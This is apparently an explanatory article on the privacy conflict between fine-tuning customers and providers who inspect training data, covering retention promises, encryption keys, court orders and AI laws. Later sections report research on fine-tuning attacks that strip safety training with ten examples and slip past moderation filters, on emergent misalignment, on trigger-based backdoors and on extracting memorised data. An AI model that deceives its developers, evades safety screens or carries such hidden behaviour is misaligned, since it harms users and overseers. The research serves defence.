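# Customer data confidentiality versus provider inspection of fine-tuning data

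## What does a fine-tuning provider hold, and what does each privacy promise cover?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a customer's examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model does the customer's task more reliably or writes in the customer's style. Companies usually cannot fine-tune a leading commercial model on their own machines, because the developer does not release the weights. Instead, they send their examples to a provider, which trains the model and hosts the tuned version. The provider may be the model's developer, as OpenAI is for its GPT models, or a cloud vendor such as Microsoft or Amazon.

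A company's fine-tuning examples often contain its most sensitive material, and it would like the provider not to keep or read any of it. The provider wants to check the data, test the tuned model and monitor how people use it, because further training can make a model harmful, whether or not the customer intends that. Contracts and product pages address this conflict with a handful of privacy promises that are easy to confuse, and telling them apart starts with knowing what the provider holds.

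### One job, from upload to use

An imaginary hospital in Toronto wants a model to draft replies to patients' messages. It gathers a few hundred old messages and the replies its nurses wrote. In one message, a patient gives her name and phone number and asks whether she should stop taking lithium before an operation. Her message and the nurse's answer become one line of the training file.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a training file in which each line pairs a prompt with the desired response. The file needs at least ten lines, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50. OpenAI also recommends realistic examples and names historical and logged data as sources, which is how real patients' information ends up in such files. The hospital uploads the file and receives an identifier for it. It can also add a validation file of held-back examples for measuring progress.

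The provider now has a copy that its systems can read. OpenAI reserves the right to run any business data through automated classifiers and safety tools, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a third-party archive of the company's privacy FAQ captured in July 2026. People can also access stored data, but the FAQ limits this to specialised contractors and to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. OpenAI also states in its *Security Measures* that it gives credentials only to employees whose job involves supporting the service.

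Next the hospital creates a job, naming a base model, the training file and a training method. The software goes through the whole file several times, and each pass is called an epoch. OpenAI's sample job ran for ten epochs and finished about fifteen minutes after it was created, but bigger jobs take hours. After each epoch the system makes a checkpoint, which is a complete, usable copy of the model, and it saves the last three. These help if the model improves early and then starts memorising the examples.

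Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps no training or validation data after a fine-tuning job completes, according to its *Encryption of custom models*, but it does store and manage the tuned model. Training metrics go to a storage bucket that the customer specifies, according to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*.

Nobody can find a phone number by reading a tuned model's weights, so to learn what the model has picked up, someone has to prompt it and read the answers. Providers do this automatically before they release the model to the customer. OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The test transcript is a further record, and it could in principle repeat parts of the training file. OpenAI reports the results by category in the job's event log, but its guide doesn't say how long it keeps the answers.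 Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* states that Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model in a private workspace for each customer and afterward keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable.

Once the nurses start using the model, prompts and outputs accumulate. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain both, for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or to prevent harm. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud and doesn't give OpenAI access to customers' data. Its automated systems look for signs of abuse and may select a sample for review. If human review follows, a team manager must approve access before an authorised employee retrieves individual records by request number from a secured workstation.

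The tuned model remains after all of this activity ends. Microsoft says customers can delete the models they tune for its "serverless" deployments but cannot download them. At OpenAI, a tuned model works until its base model shuts down. OpenAI has already closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. It plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with all their tuned versions, on 14 January.

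### Why zero retention does not fit a training job

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store prompts or outputs after it has processed a request, apart from some listed exceptions. This is fairly simple for a single request, because the provider only needs the text in memory until the model has replied.

Training software rereads the patient's line in every epoch, so the file must be stored after the upload request ends. OpenAI accordingly lists both file storage and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Both persist until the customer deletes them, even with ZDR switched on, though the customer can set an expiry date for the file. Requests to the finished model are eligible because they go through the ordinary chat endpoints. The hospital could therefore have ZDR for every message its nurses send to the tuned model while OpenAI still stores the training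 file.

Even if the provider deletes the file as soon as the job ends, as AWS in effect does, the model weights the hospital paid for remain, and they can contain pieces of the file. AWS warns customers that tuned models "can replay some of the fine tuning data while generating completions". It advises customers who have trained on confidential data by mistake to delete the model, filter the data and train again.

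Researchers measure this memorisation by trying to get the data back out. The definition in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) is a common one. Cut a training example into a prefix of length k and a suffix. Give the tuned model the prefix and let it continue by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). If the output contains the suffix exactly, the model has memorised it. The score for a whole training set is a percentage:

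Mem = 100 × (number of memorised suffixes) ÷ (number of examples in the training data)

In the hospital's case, the prefix might be everything in the message before the phone number. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on emails from the Enron corpus, repeating some examples more often than others. They then prompted each model with the text that came before a phone number in an email. An attacker can do this without access to the weights, but must be able to query the model and know something about how the record begins.

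Exact matching would miss an output that paraphrased the patient's lithium question, which would matter a good deal to the hospital. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a looser definition that counts any output containing information from a training suffix, as judged by a similarity measure. It also gives a counterfactual definition, which measures how much better models trained on an example do on it than models trained without it. This distinguishes what the model learned from the record and what it could have guessed anyway.

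How much leaks in practice is disputed. Many customers' jobs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA tuning "highly resistant" to extraction, even under relaxed criteria for what counts as memorised. That is reassuring for the hospital, but the extraction method on which the study builds starts the model from a blank prompt and lets it write freely. Extraction is easier for someone who already knows the patient's name and the opening of her message, and the researchers caution that the choice of method can change the conclusion considerably.

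Diffusion language models may also leak in the other direction, from response to prompt, because they fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests whether someone who knows a model's response can recover the private prompt behind it. For the hospital, that would mean recovering the patient's question from a nurse's answer.

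All of this concerns the customer's data, but fine-tuning can also make a model output text that it memorised in its earlier training, which is a problem for the developer and for copyright holders. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. Those results are not evidence that a hospital's training file will leak.

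The tuned model may well never output the patient's number, but no one can guarantee that. A provider that stores the model's weights also cannot truthfully claim to have kept nothing derived from the data.

### Five promises

**A no-training promise** applies to the provider's own models, not to the model the customer is fine-tuning. OpenAI does not train its own models on business customers' data by default, and it reserves a custom model for the customer who made it. The patient's phone number should therefore not turn up in the next GPT. But OpenAI's services agreement still lets it use customer content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. An employee who opened the patient's record during an abuse investigation would not break this promise.

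**No retention.** Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention (ZDR) as storing nothing at rest after the response returns, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. If a nurse sends the patient's message to a model under ZDR, an intruder who gets into the provider's storage next month should find no copy. The provider's software still reads the message while handling it. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours, to speed up later requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* sensibly advises buyers to ask about logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts and responses.

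**No human review.** A provider can keep data and still bar its staff from reading it. Under OpenAI's Private Retention, customer content stays in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, and no employee reviews it unless the law requires it. The patient's message would then be stored and pass through automated checks without an employee reading about her lithium. Protection against a break-in would depend on the encryption.

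**Customer-managed keys.** By default the provider manages the encryption itself, as Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* describes for training data and tuned models. A customer can usually supply its own key instead, but the protection is limited. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the hospital's file with it. The hospital's key system then encrypts the data key under a master key that OpenAI never sees, and OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the file. To read the file, OpenAI sends the encrypted data key to the hospital's system, which decrypts it and sends it back. Someone who steals only the disks therefore can't read the file. But OpenAI's own software has standing permission to request decryption, because training requires it. OpenAI also holds data keys in memory for about an hour, according to its *EKM Technical FAQ*, so the hospital's key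 records won't show every time OpenAI decrypts something.

The hospital gains the power to withdraw access. Within about an hour of the hospital revoking permission, OpenAI can no longer decrypt the stored data. OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle* lists earlier tuned models among the things the customer can then no longer use. AWS's system works similarly. Its permission lasts as long as the tuned model, but the customer can revoke it at any time. Revocation doesn't undo any reading that a person or program has already done. OpenAI also describes its encryption key feature as covering "application state", the data a function must keep to do its work, and lists abuse monitoring logs separately. The hospital should ask whether its key covers those logs.

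**Storage in a chosen region.** A Toronto hospital can have OpenAI store content in Canada for supported services. But OpenAI does not offer regional processing there, so it may process and temporarily store the patient's message outside Canada. Microsoft's "Global" deployments similarly store data in the customer's geography but process it wherever the model runs. A regional promise covers where the stored copy is kept, but mostly not who may read it. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, however, Microsoft's reviewers are also located there.

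### Checks in memory and stored logs

A provider can truthfully promise not to store a message and still inspect it. When the nurse's request arrives, a classifier (a model that sorts text by type of harm) can label the patient's words while they are in memory, and the system clears them when the request ends. If the system logs the message, it writes the text to disk with the account and the time, and a program or a reviewer can return to it days later.

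Microsoft filters prompts and outputs in real time and separately stores material for human reviewers. For customers approved for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring, it stops the storage and human review, but automated review may continue as the text passes through. These customers can confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by checking that the ContentLogging attribute in their account settings is "false".

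A provider can keep safety classifications after the text itself is gone. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR. In a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, OpenAI says that such classifications are metadata and contain none of the business data. That is true, but a label can still be revealing. An outsider who saw a run of self-harm flags on a psychiatric clinic's account would learn something about its patients without reading anything they wrote.

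A provider that checks a request only in memory cannot recheck it later. If a filter flags the lithium question by mistake, the provider has the label but no text to test it against. The check also cannot connect Monday's request with Thursday's. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually. Training files are a partial exception. A scanner may keep only its verdict on the hospital's file, but if the file stays on the provider's disks until the customer deletes it, as at OpenAI, the provider could technically inspect it again.

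## Which duties push customers towards secrecy and providers towards inspection?

Statutes, contracts and court orders determine whether OpenAI may go back to the hospital's stored training file and whether it ever has to. Customers and providers both cite real legal duties when they argue about inspection, but most of those duties settle less than people assume.

### What customers owe to patients, clients and partners

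The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US federal law on health privacy, covers American hospitals. It doesn't cover the Toronto hospital, but an American hospital with the same project would need a business associate agreement (BAA) with its provider. According to the law firm Hunton, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services allows hospitals to store and process electronic health records with a cloud service if they have such an agreement. The agreement must state how the provider may use and disclose the records and require the provider to protect them.

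A hospital still needs this contract if it encrypts its records and manages the key itself, though doing so may make the records safer. Cloud companies and hospitals had debated whether HIPAA applied to a company that stored encrypted records but lacked the key to read them. The department decided that it did, according to ZwillGen (2016), another law firm.

A BAA can also allow the provider's staff to read records. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare addendum send patient data to eligible functions "even if data is retained", under either Private Retention or Safety Retention. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. So HIPAA does not rule out human review, at least on OpenAI's reading. Neither arrangement covers fine-tuning jobs, so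 an American hospital would have to ask separately whether its agreement extends to a training file of patients' messages.

Law firms worry about privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of an opponent's hands in court. A firm that lets outsiders read those communications may lose the protection. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review Your Azure AI Prompts and Responses* relays the legal technology writer Casey Flaherty's complaint that Microsoft employees could read flagged prompts. Until he read the terms, he had assumed that using Microsoft for AI was like using it for cloud storage. He also found that Microsoft had exempted its own Copilot product from the same review.

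Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These customers wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review anything suspicious, and the largest US banks made similar demands when Anthropic designed a system in which customers hold the logs. This is a vendor's summary of what its customers told it, and it doesn't name the rules.

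The owner of a trade secret can show it to anyone, but courts protect it only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A manufacturer that puts a formula into a training file therefore needs a confidentiality clause that binds the provider. Companies also hold secrets that belong to their clients and partners. If a consultancy has promised that only named staff will see a client's sales figures, it can't upload them without the client's permission, even if the provider promises to keep them confidential.

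The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the broadest rules, covering personal data of every kind. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller". A company that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor", and a processor's own supplier is a "sub-processor". A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes can become a controller itself, so the contract needs to state whether the provider keeps abuse logs for its own purposes or the customer's.

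Under the principle of data minimisation, organisations should use no more personal data than their purpose requires. A European hospital should remove phone numbers from its file before uploading it if the model would learn to draft replies just as well without them. The GDPR also limits how long organisations keep data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for." The regulation doesn't give a number of days, so a provider can argue that it needs 30 days of prompts to catch abuse, and the controller has to judge whether that is true.

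### Why another company's storage means notices and new contracts

Many organisations use a tuned model without dealing with its provider. For example, a clinic in Lyon might buy a message-drafting tool from a small software company that runs a tuned model at an American provider. The clinic is then the controller, the software company is its processor and the provider is a sub-processor.

The software company needs the clinic's specific or general authorisation before it brings in the provider. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the contract usually lists approved sub-processors, and the processor also publishes the list online and uses it to notify controllers of proposed changes. If the company serves 400 clinics, adding one sub-processor means notifying all 400, and any of them may ask questions or object.

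The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, expects controllers to have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, along with a description of the processing, according to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*. The supply chain can include companies that few customers would think of. For example, OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its American and European regional addresses inside the region.

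A provider that reads the clinic's text only in memory is already processing it, so it belongs on the list even under ZDR. If it starts storing the text, its name stays on the list but its description changes. Where the copy is stored, how long it is kept and who can open it may each contradict what the software company has promised its clinics. Anthropic's customers told it that adding a "trusted data vendor" meant notifying all of their own customers, updating contracts, and meeting internal rules on secure storage and audits. This tedious, expensive work explains much of the resistance to retention even where the law would allow it.

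### The preservation order in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

A court can suspend a provider's deletion schedule, as happened to OpenAI's customers in 2025. *The New York Times* and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang denied a request to preserve all the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

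By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would take such steps without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) directed it in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and Wang refused within days. Wang thought it premature to weigh the burden on OpenAI against the value of the evidence, according to Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using the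 model to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists who was affected by the data preservation order. The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and developers using OpenAI's API (its interface for other companies' software) without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers, or requests to ZDR endpoints. OpenAI does store Enterprise chats, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded those customers. For ZDR requests, OpenAI had no stored prompts or outputs to preserve. ZDR is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on how a judge defines the scope of a future order.

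The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides negotiated and the court approved on 9 October, ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to more than 80 web domains that the publishers had identified, many of them small news sites.

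OpenAI said later that month that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining data, and that it would not give the data to the *Times* "at this time". It was also fighting a separate order to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations.

Wang's order covered output logs and did not mention training files or tuned models. If a hospital had used a tuned model without ZDR, the order would have preserved its nurses' draft replies, including any patient information in them. It seems a future order could also preserve the training file, which ZDR doesn't cover. A court that can suspend a 30-day deletion schedule can presumably also stop a provider from deleting a file at the customer's request. The hospital's best protection is to delete the file as soon as training ends, before anyone has a reason to ask for it.

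While the order was in force, the software developer Simon Willison called it a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI and thought that API customers might move to providers outside its reach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) describes organisations "scrambling" to adopt ZDR agreements, though it doesn't say how many did. Maatman and colleagues, discussing the same case, advised companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users or regions. In their view, courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for destroying evidence. Their advice is sensible for a provider that stores logs, but a customer that reads it may well prefer a provider that stores none.

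### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Providers have legal duties too, and one of them overrides ZDR. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online provider with "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for any later one.

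The duty applies only once a provider knows about the material. Congress specified that providers need not monitor their customers or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for it. A provider that never scanned would not violate the statute, although it would presumably host more abuse.

OpenAI scans image and file inputs when they arrive. If a classifier detects potential CSAM, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, whatever the customer's privacy settings. OpenAI attributes this exception to its legal duty to report, but that is only part of the explanation. The duty applies once someone at OpenAI knows what the image shows, and OpenAI chose to run the scan that leads to that knowledge.

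After the report, the law does require the provider to preserve the report's contents for a year, along with other reasonably accessible files that may give context, in a secure place with limited staff access. The period was 90 days until May 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Because of this duty, a provider can't offer ZDR without an exception for preserved material unless it also stops inspecting customers' data.

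The exception can also affect innocent customers. If a nurse sent the model a clinical photograph of a child and the classifier misclassified it, an OpenAI reviewer would see a patient's image that ZDR would otherwise have kept from staff. The patient's written question about lithium wouldn't trigger the exception, which OpenAI describes only for images.

### What AI laws require of developers

Newer laws deal with AI models directly. The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations,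 the provider must also test it adversarially, secure it, reduce its risks, and track, document and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

Fine-tuning could turn a customer into a provider with duties of its own. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Outsiders rarely know how much computing power that training used. According to the law firm Freshfields, a customer who can't estimate it should set the threshold at one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

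The hospital is nowhere near this. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens processed. Suppose the hospital has 300 examples of 500 tokens each and trains for ten epochs, which makes 1.5 million tokens. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the job takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁶ = 9 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is one-third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the job would have to be nearly four million times larger to reach it. Even a customer that crossed it would only need to document its changes and its new training data. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

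The original developer keeps its duties after customers start tuning the model. None of the duties on the Commission's list requires it to read customers' prompts or training files. The duty to track serious incidents comes closest, because a developer that does no monitoring will find few of them. But the list doesn't prescribe how to find incidents, and a developer could rely partly on complaints or customer reports.

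The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

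The definition is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

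If the hospital's tuned model gave one patient dangerous advice about lithium, that would probably not count, even if she died.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same definition with a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough facts to reasonably believe that it has. The second condition stops a developer from delaying its report by putting off a formal decision. That condition still depends on facts the developer has learned, and neither state's reporting rule requires anyone to search customer data for incidents.

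When a cloud vendor hosts a developer's model, the company with the duty to report may not hold the customer's data. A company that only hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer under New York law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a customer misuses a tuned OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, the duty to report falls on OpenAI, which has no access to that customer's data. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, seems to have anticipated a problem like this when she signed the original bill. Her memorandum, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. The amended reporting section has no such provision,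 though a developer could presumably still explain the gap in its report.

When a law's requirements depend on what a developer knows, a developer with less information has less to report. California partly offsets this for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This can turn a voluntary inspection policy into a legal obligation, because a developer whose framework promises to monitor customers' use for signs of catastrophic misuse can't quietly stop doing so.

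### Does the law forbid inspection?

The GDPR protects personal data, which a chip design usually doesn't contain, however secret it is. It allows a processor to store and examine personal data on the controller's instructions. HIPAA similarly allows a cloud provider to store health records under a business associate agreement. CX Today therefore overstated the law when it reported, as companies resisted Anthropic's retention rule in 2026, that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data "violates" privacy frameworks and the GDPR. In most cases, the customer needs a contract that permits inspection, but it often has an older one that doesn't.

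A provider still can't use health records in ways that its BAA doesn't permit, and a processor can't bring in a sub-processor without authorisation. According to Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' articles, a processor also can't depart from the controller's instructions unless EU or member state law requires it. That exception doesn't cover American law, yet a US court can order an American provider to keep data that a European controller has told it to delete. IAPP notes that a contract can't solve this problem with a blanket reference to all laws. OpenAI was in roughly this position for several months of 2025, when it saved logs from Europe under Wang's order.

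Rules about who may see a document give customers a stronger reason to object to human review than to automated checks. A bank that has to control who reads non-public information has good reason to keep someone at OpenAI from opening it, but less reason to object to a classifier that reads the text in memory and returns a label, provided the label doesn't reveal too much.

Much of the inspection that customers dislike is company policy. None of these laws requires a provider to keep abuse logs for 30 days, have employees read flagged prompts or scan a training file. The companies in CX Today were also objecting to a policy, the 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced for its strongest models in June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned buyers that this policy overrode the zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated.

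Providers can waive their own policies, but they attach conditions. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention (ZDR) or modified abuse monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules and for meeting any legal moderation and reporting duties. A hospital granted either exemption would therefore have to do some of its own monitoring.

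## What does inspecting the training data and the tuned model reveal?

A provider that inspects a fine-tuning job checks for both intended and unintended harm. One customer might deliberately train a model to explain how to make weapons. Another, such as a hospital, might upload its nurses' replies and unintentionally get a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests. The training file and the tuned model can both give evidence of such harm, but neither shows all of it.

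### How a few examples can undo safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that a little fine-tuning can reverse that training. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave the tuned models 330 harmful instructions of kinds that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

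To imitate a malicious customer, the researchers trained models for five epochs on ten harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than 20 cents. Llama-2's rose from 0.3% to 50%, and to 80% with a hundred examples. They then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to take on an obedient persona. After ten epochs on these, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 0% to 87.3%.

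Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, represented the well-meaning customer's data. One epoch on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% on Alpaca and 12.1% on Dolly.

The mathematics of training makes this less surprising. Fine-tuning starts from a model with weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that minimises

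−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is the user's message in example i, aᵢ is the answer the customer wants and sᵢ is any standing instruction that comes before the message. The sum gets smaller as the customer's answers become more probable. Nothing in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse to help with a bomb, so refusals can wear away as a side effect. With Llama-2, higher learning rates (larger steps in the weights) and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse, which means that a careless choice of settings can matter as well as the data.

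A provider can reduce some of this harm without reading the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into a file of 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 refusal examples to the Alpaca data lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. Both rates are still far above the model's rate before fine-tuning.

### Narrow data with broad effects

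GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from its exact figures. But researchers have since found a stranger effect in newer models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and call it "emergent misalignment".

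The journal's Japanese press summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that the tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, the tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

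One explanation is that general bad behaviour is easier to learn than bad behaviour confined to one task. Soligo (2026) compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* and found that the general version both fitted the training data and survived disturbance better. The model learned the narrow version only when training included a penalty that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, based on KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ).

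Other researchers have repeated the experiment with controls. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models tuned on insecure code with models tuned the same way on secure code. Alignment fell after the insecure training in all four model families tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication on GPT-4o in which deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but it cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, so a provider can't look up the rate for a particular customer's job.

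Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice, and even on harmless or unrelated data. If old replies from one of the hospital's clinics gave dangerous advice about stopping lithium, a model tuned on them might therefore misbehave on other topics too.

### What the data alone can show

The simplest inspection runs each line of the training file through a moderation classifier. When Qi and colleagues tested this on their 100 openly harmful examples, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and OpenAI's check on fine-tuning files at the time blocked none of them. GPT-4, given the same examples and a usage policy, gave all 100 the highest harm score. A provider willing to pay for a more capable model can therefore catch blatant cases. But GPT-4 and the other tools flagged none of the ten obedience examples,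 and most of Alpaca contains nothing that a line-by-line check would flag.

A more ambitious approach is to predict how the whole file will change the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The task in each item is to predict whether tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure. They determined the correct answer by tuning the model and comparing its replies to 200 multiple-choice questions with those of the original model.

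Leading models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't.

Chen and colleagues got a better result by splitting up the problem. An AI agent samples 100 to 200 of the file's 1,000 rows and reports any corrupting patterns. A second step turns the report into scores, and a simple statistical model combines these with background information:

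p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

Here α is how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs, γ is how coherently the data push towards it, B is the strongest push towards any failure, and b is how often the model failed before tuning. The weights w come from past cases. This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on models stronger than any it had learned from. Its accuracy was 69.7% on a test set in which half the cases were failures.

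An AI reader can therefore extract useful information from a customer's file before training starts, without an employee opening it. But its forecasts are wrong three times in ten, which is too often for them alone to determine whether the hospital gets its model. The multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious rows from UltraChat, a public set of conversations that passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, the resulting models usually did better on the questions. In longer simulated conversations, the improvement was too small to distinguish them from models trained on the unfiltered data.

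A filter may find nothing suspicious in some training data that makes a model misbehave. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model switched to the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first. The researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this kind of generalisation. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen similar to Anthropic's own and still make a small research model misaligned. The test was deliberately one-sided and let a Claude model practise against the screen.

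### What the tuned model shows without the data

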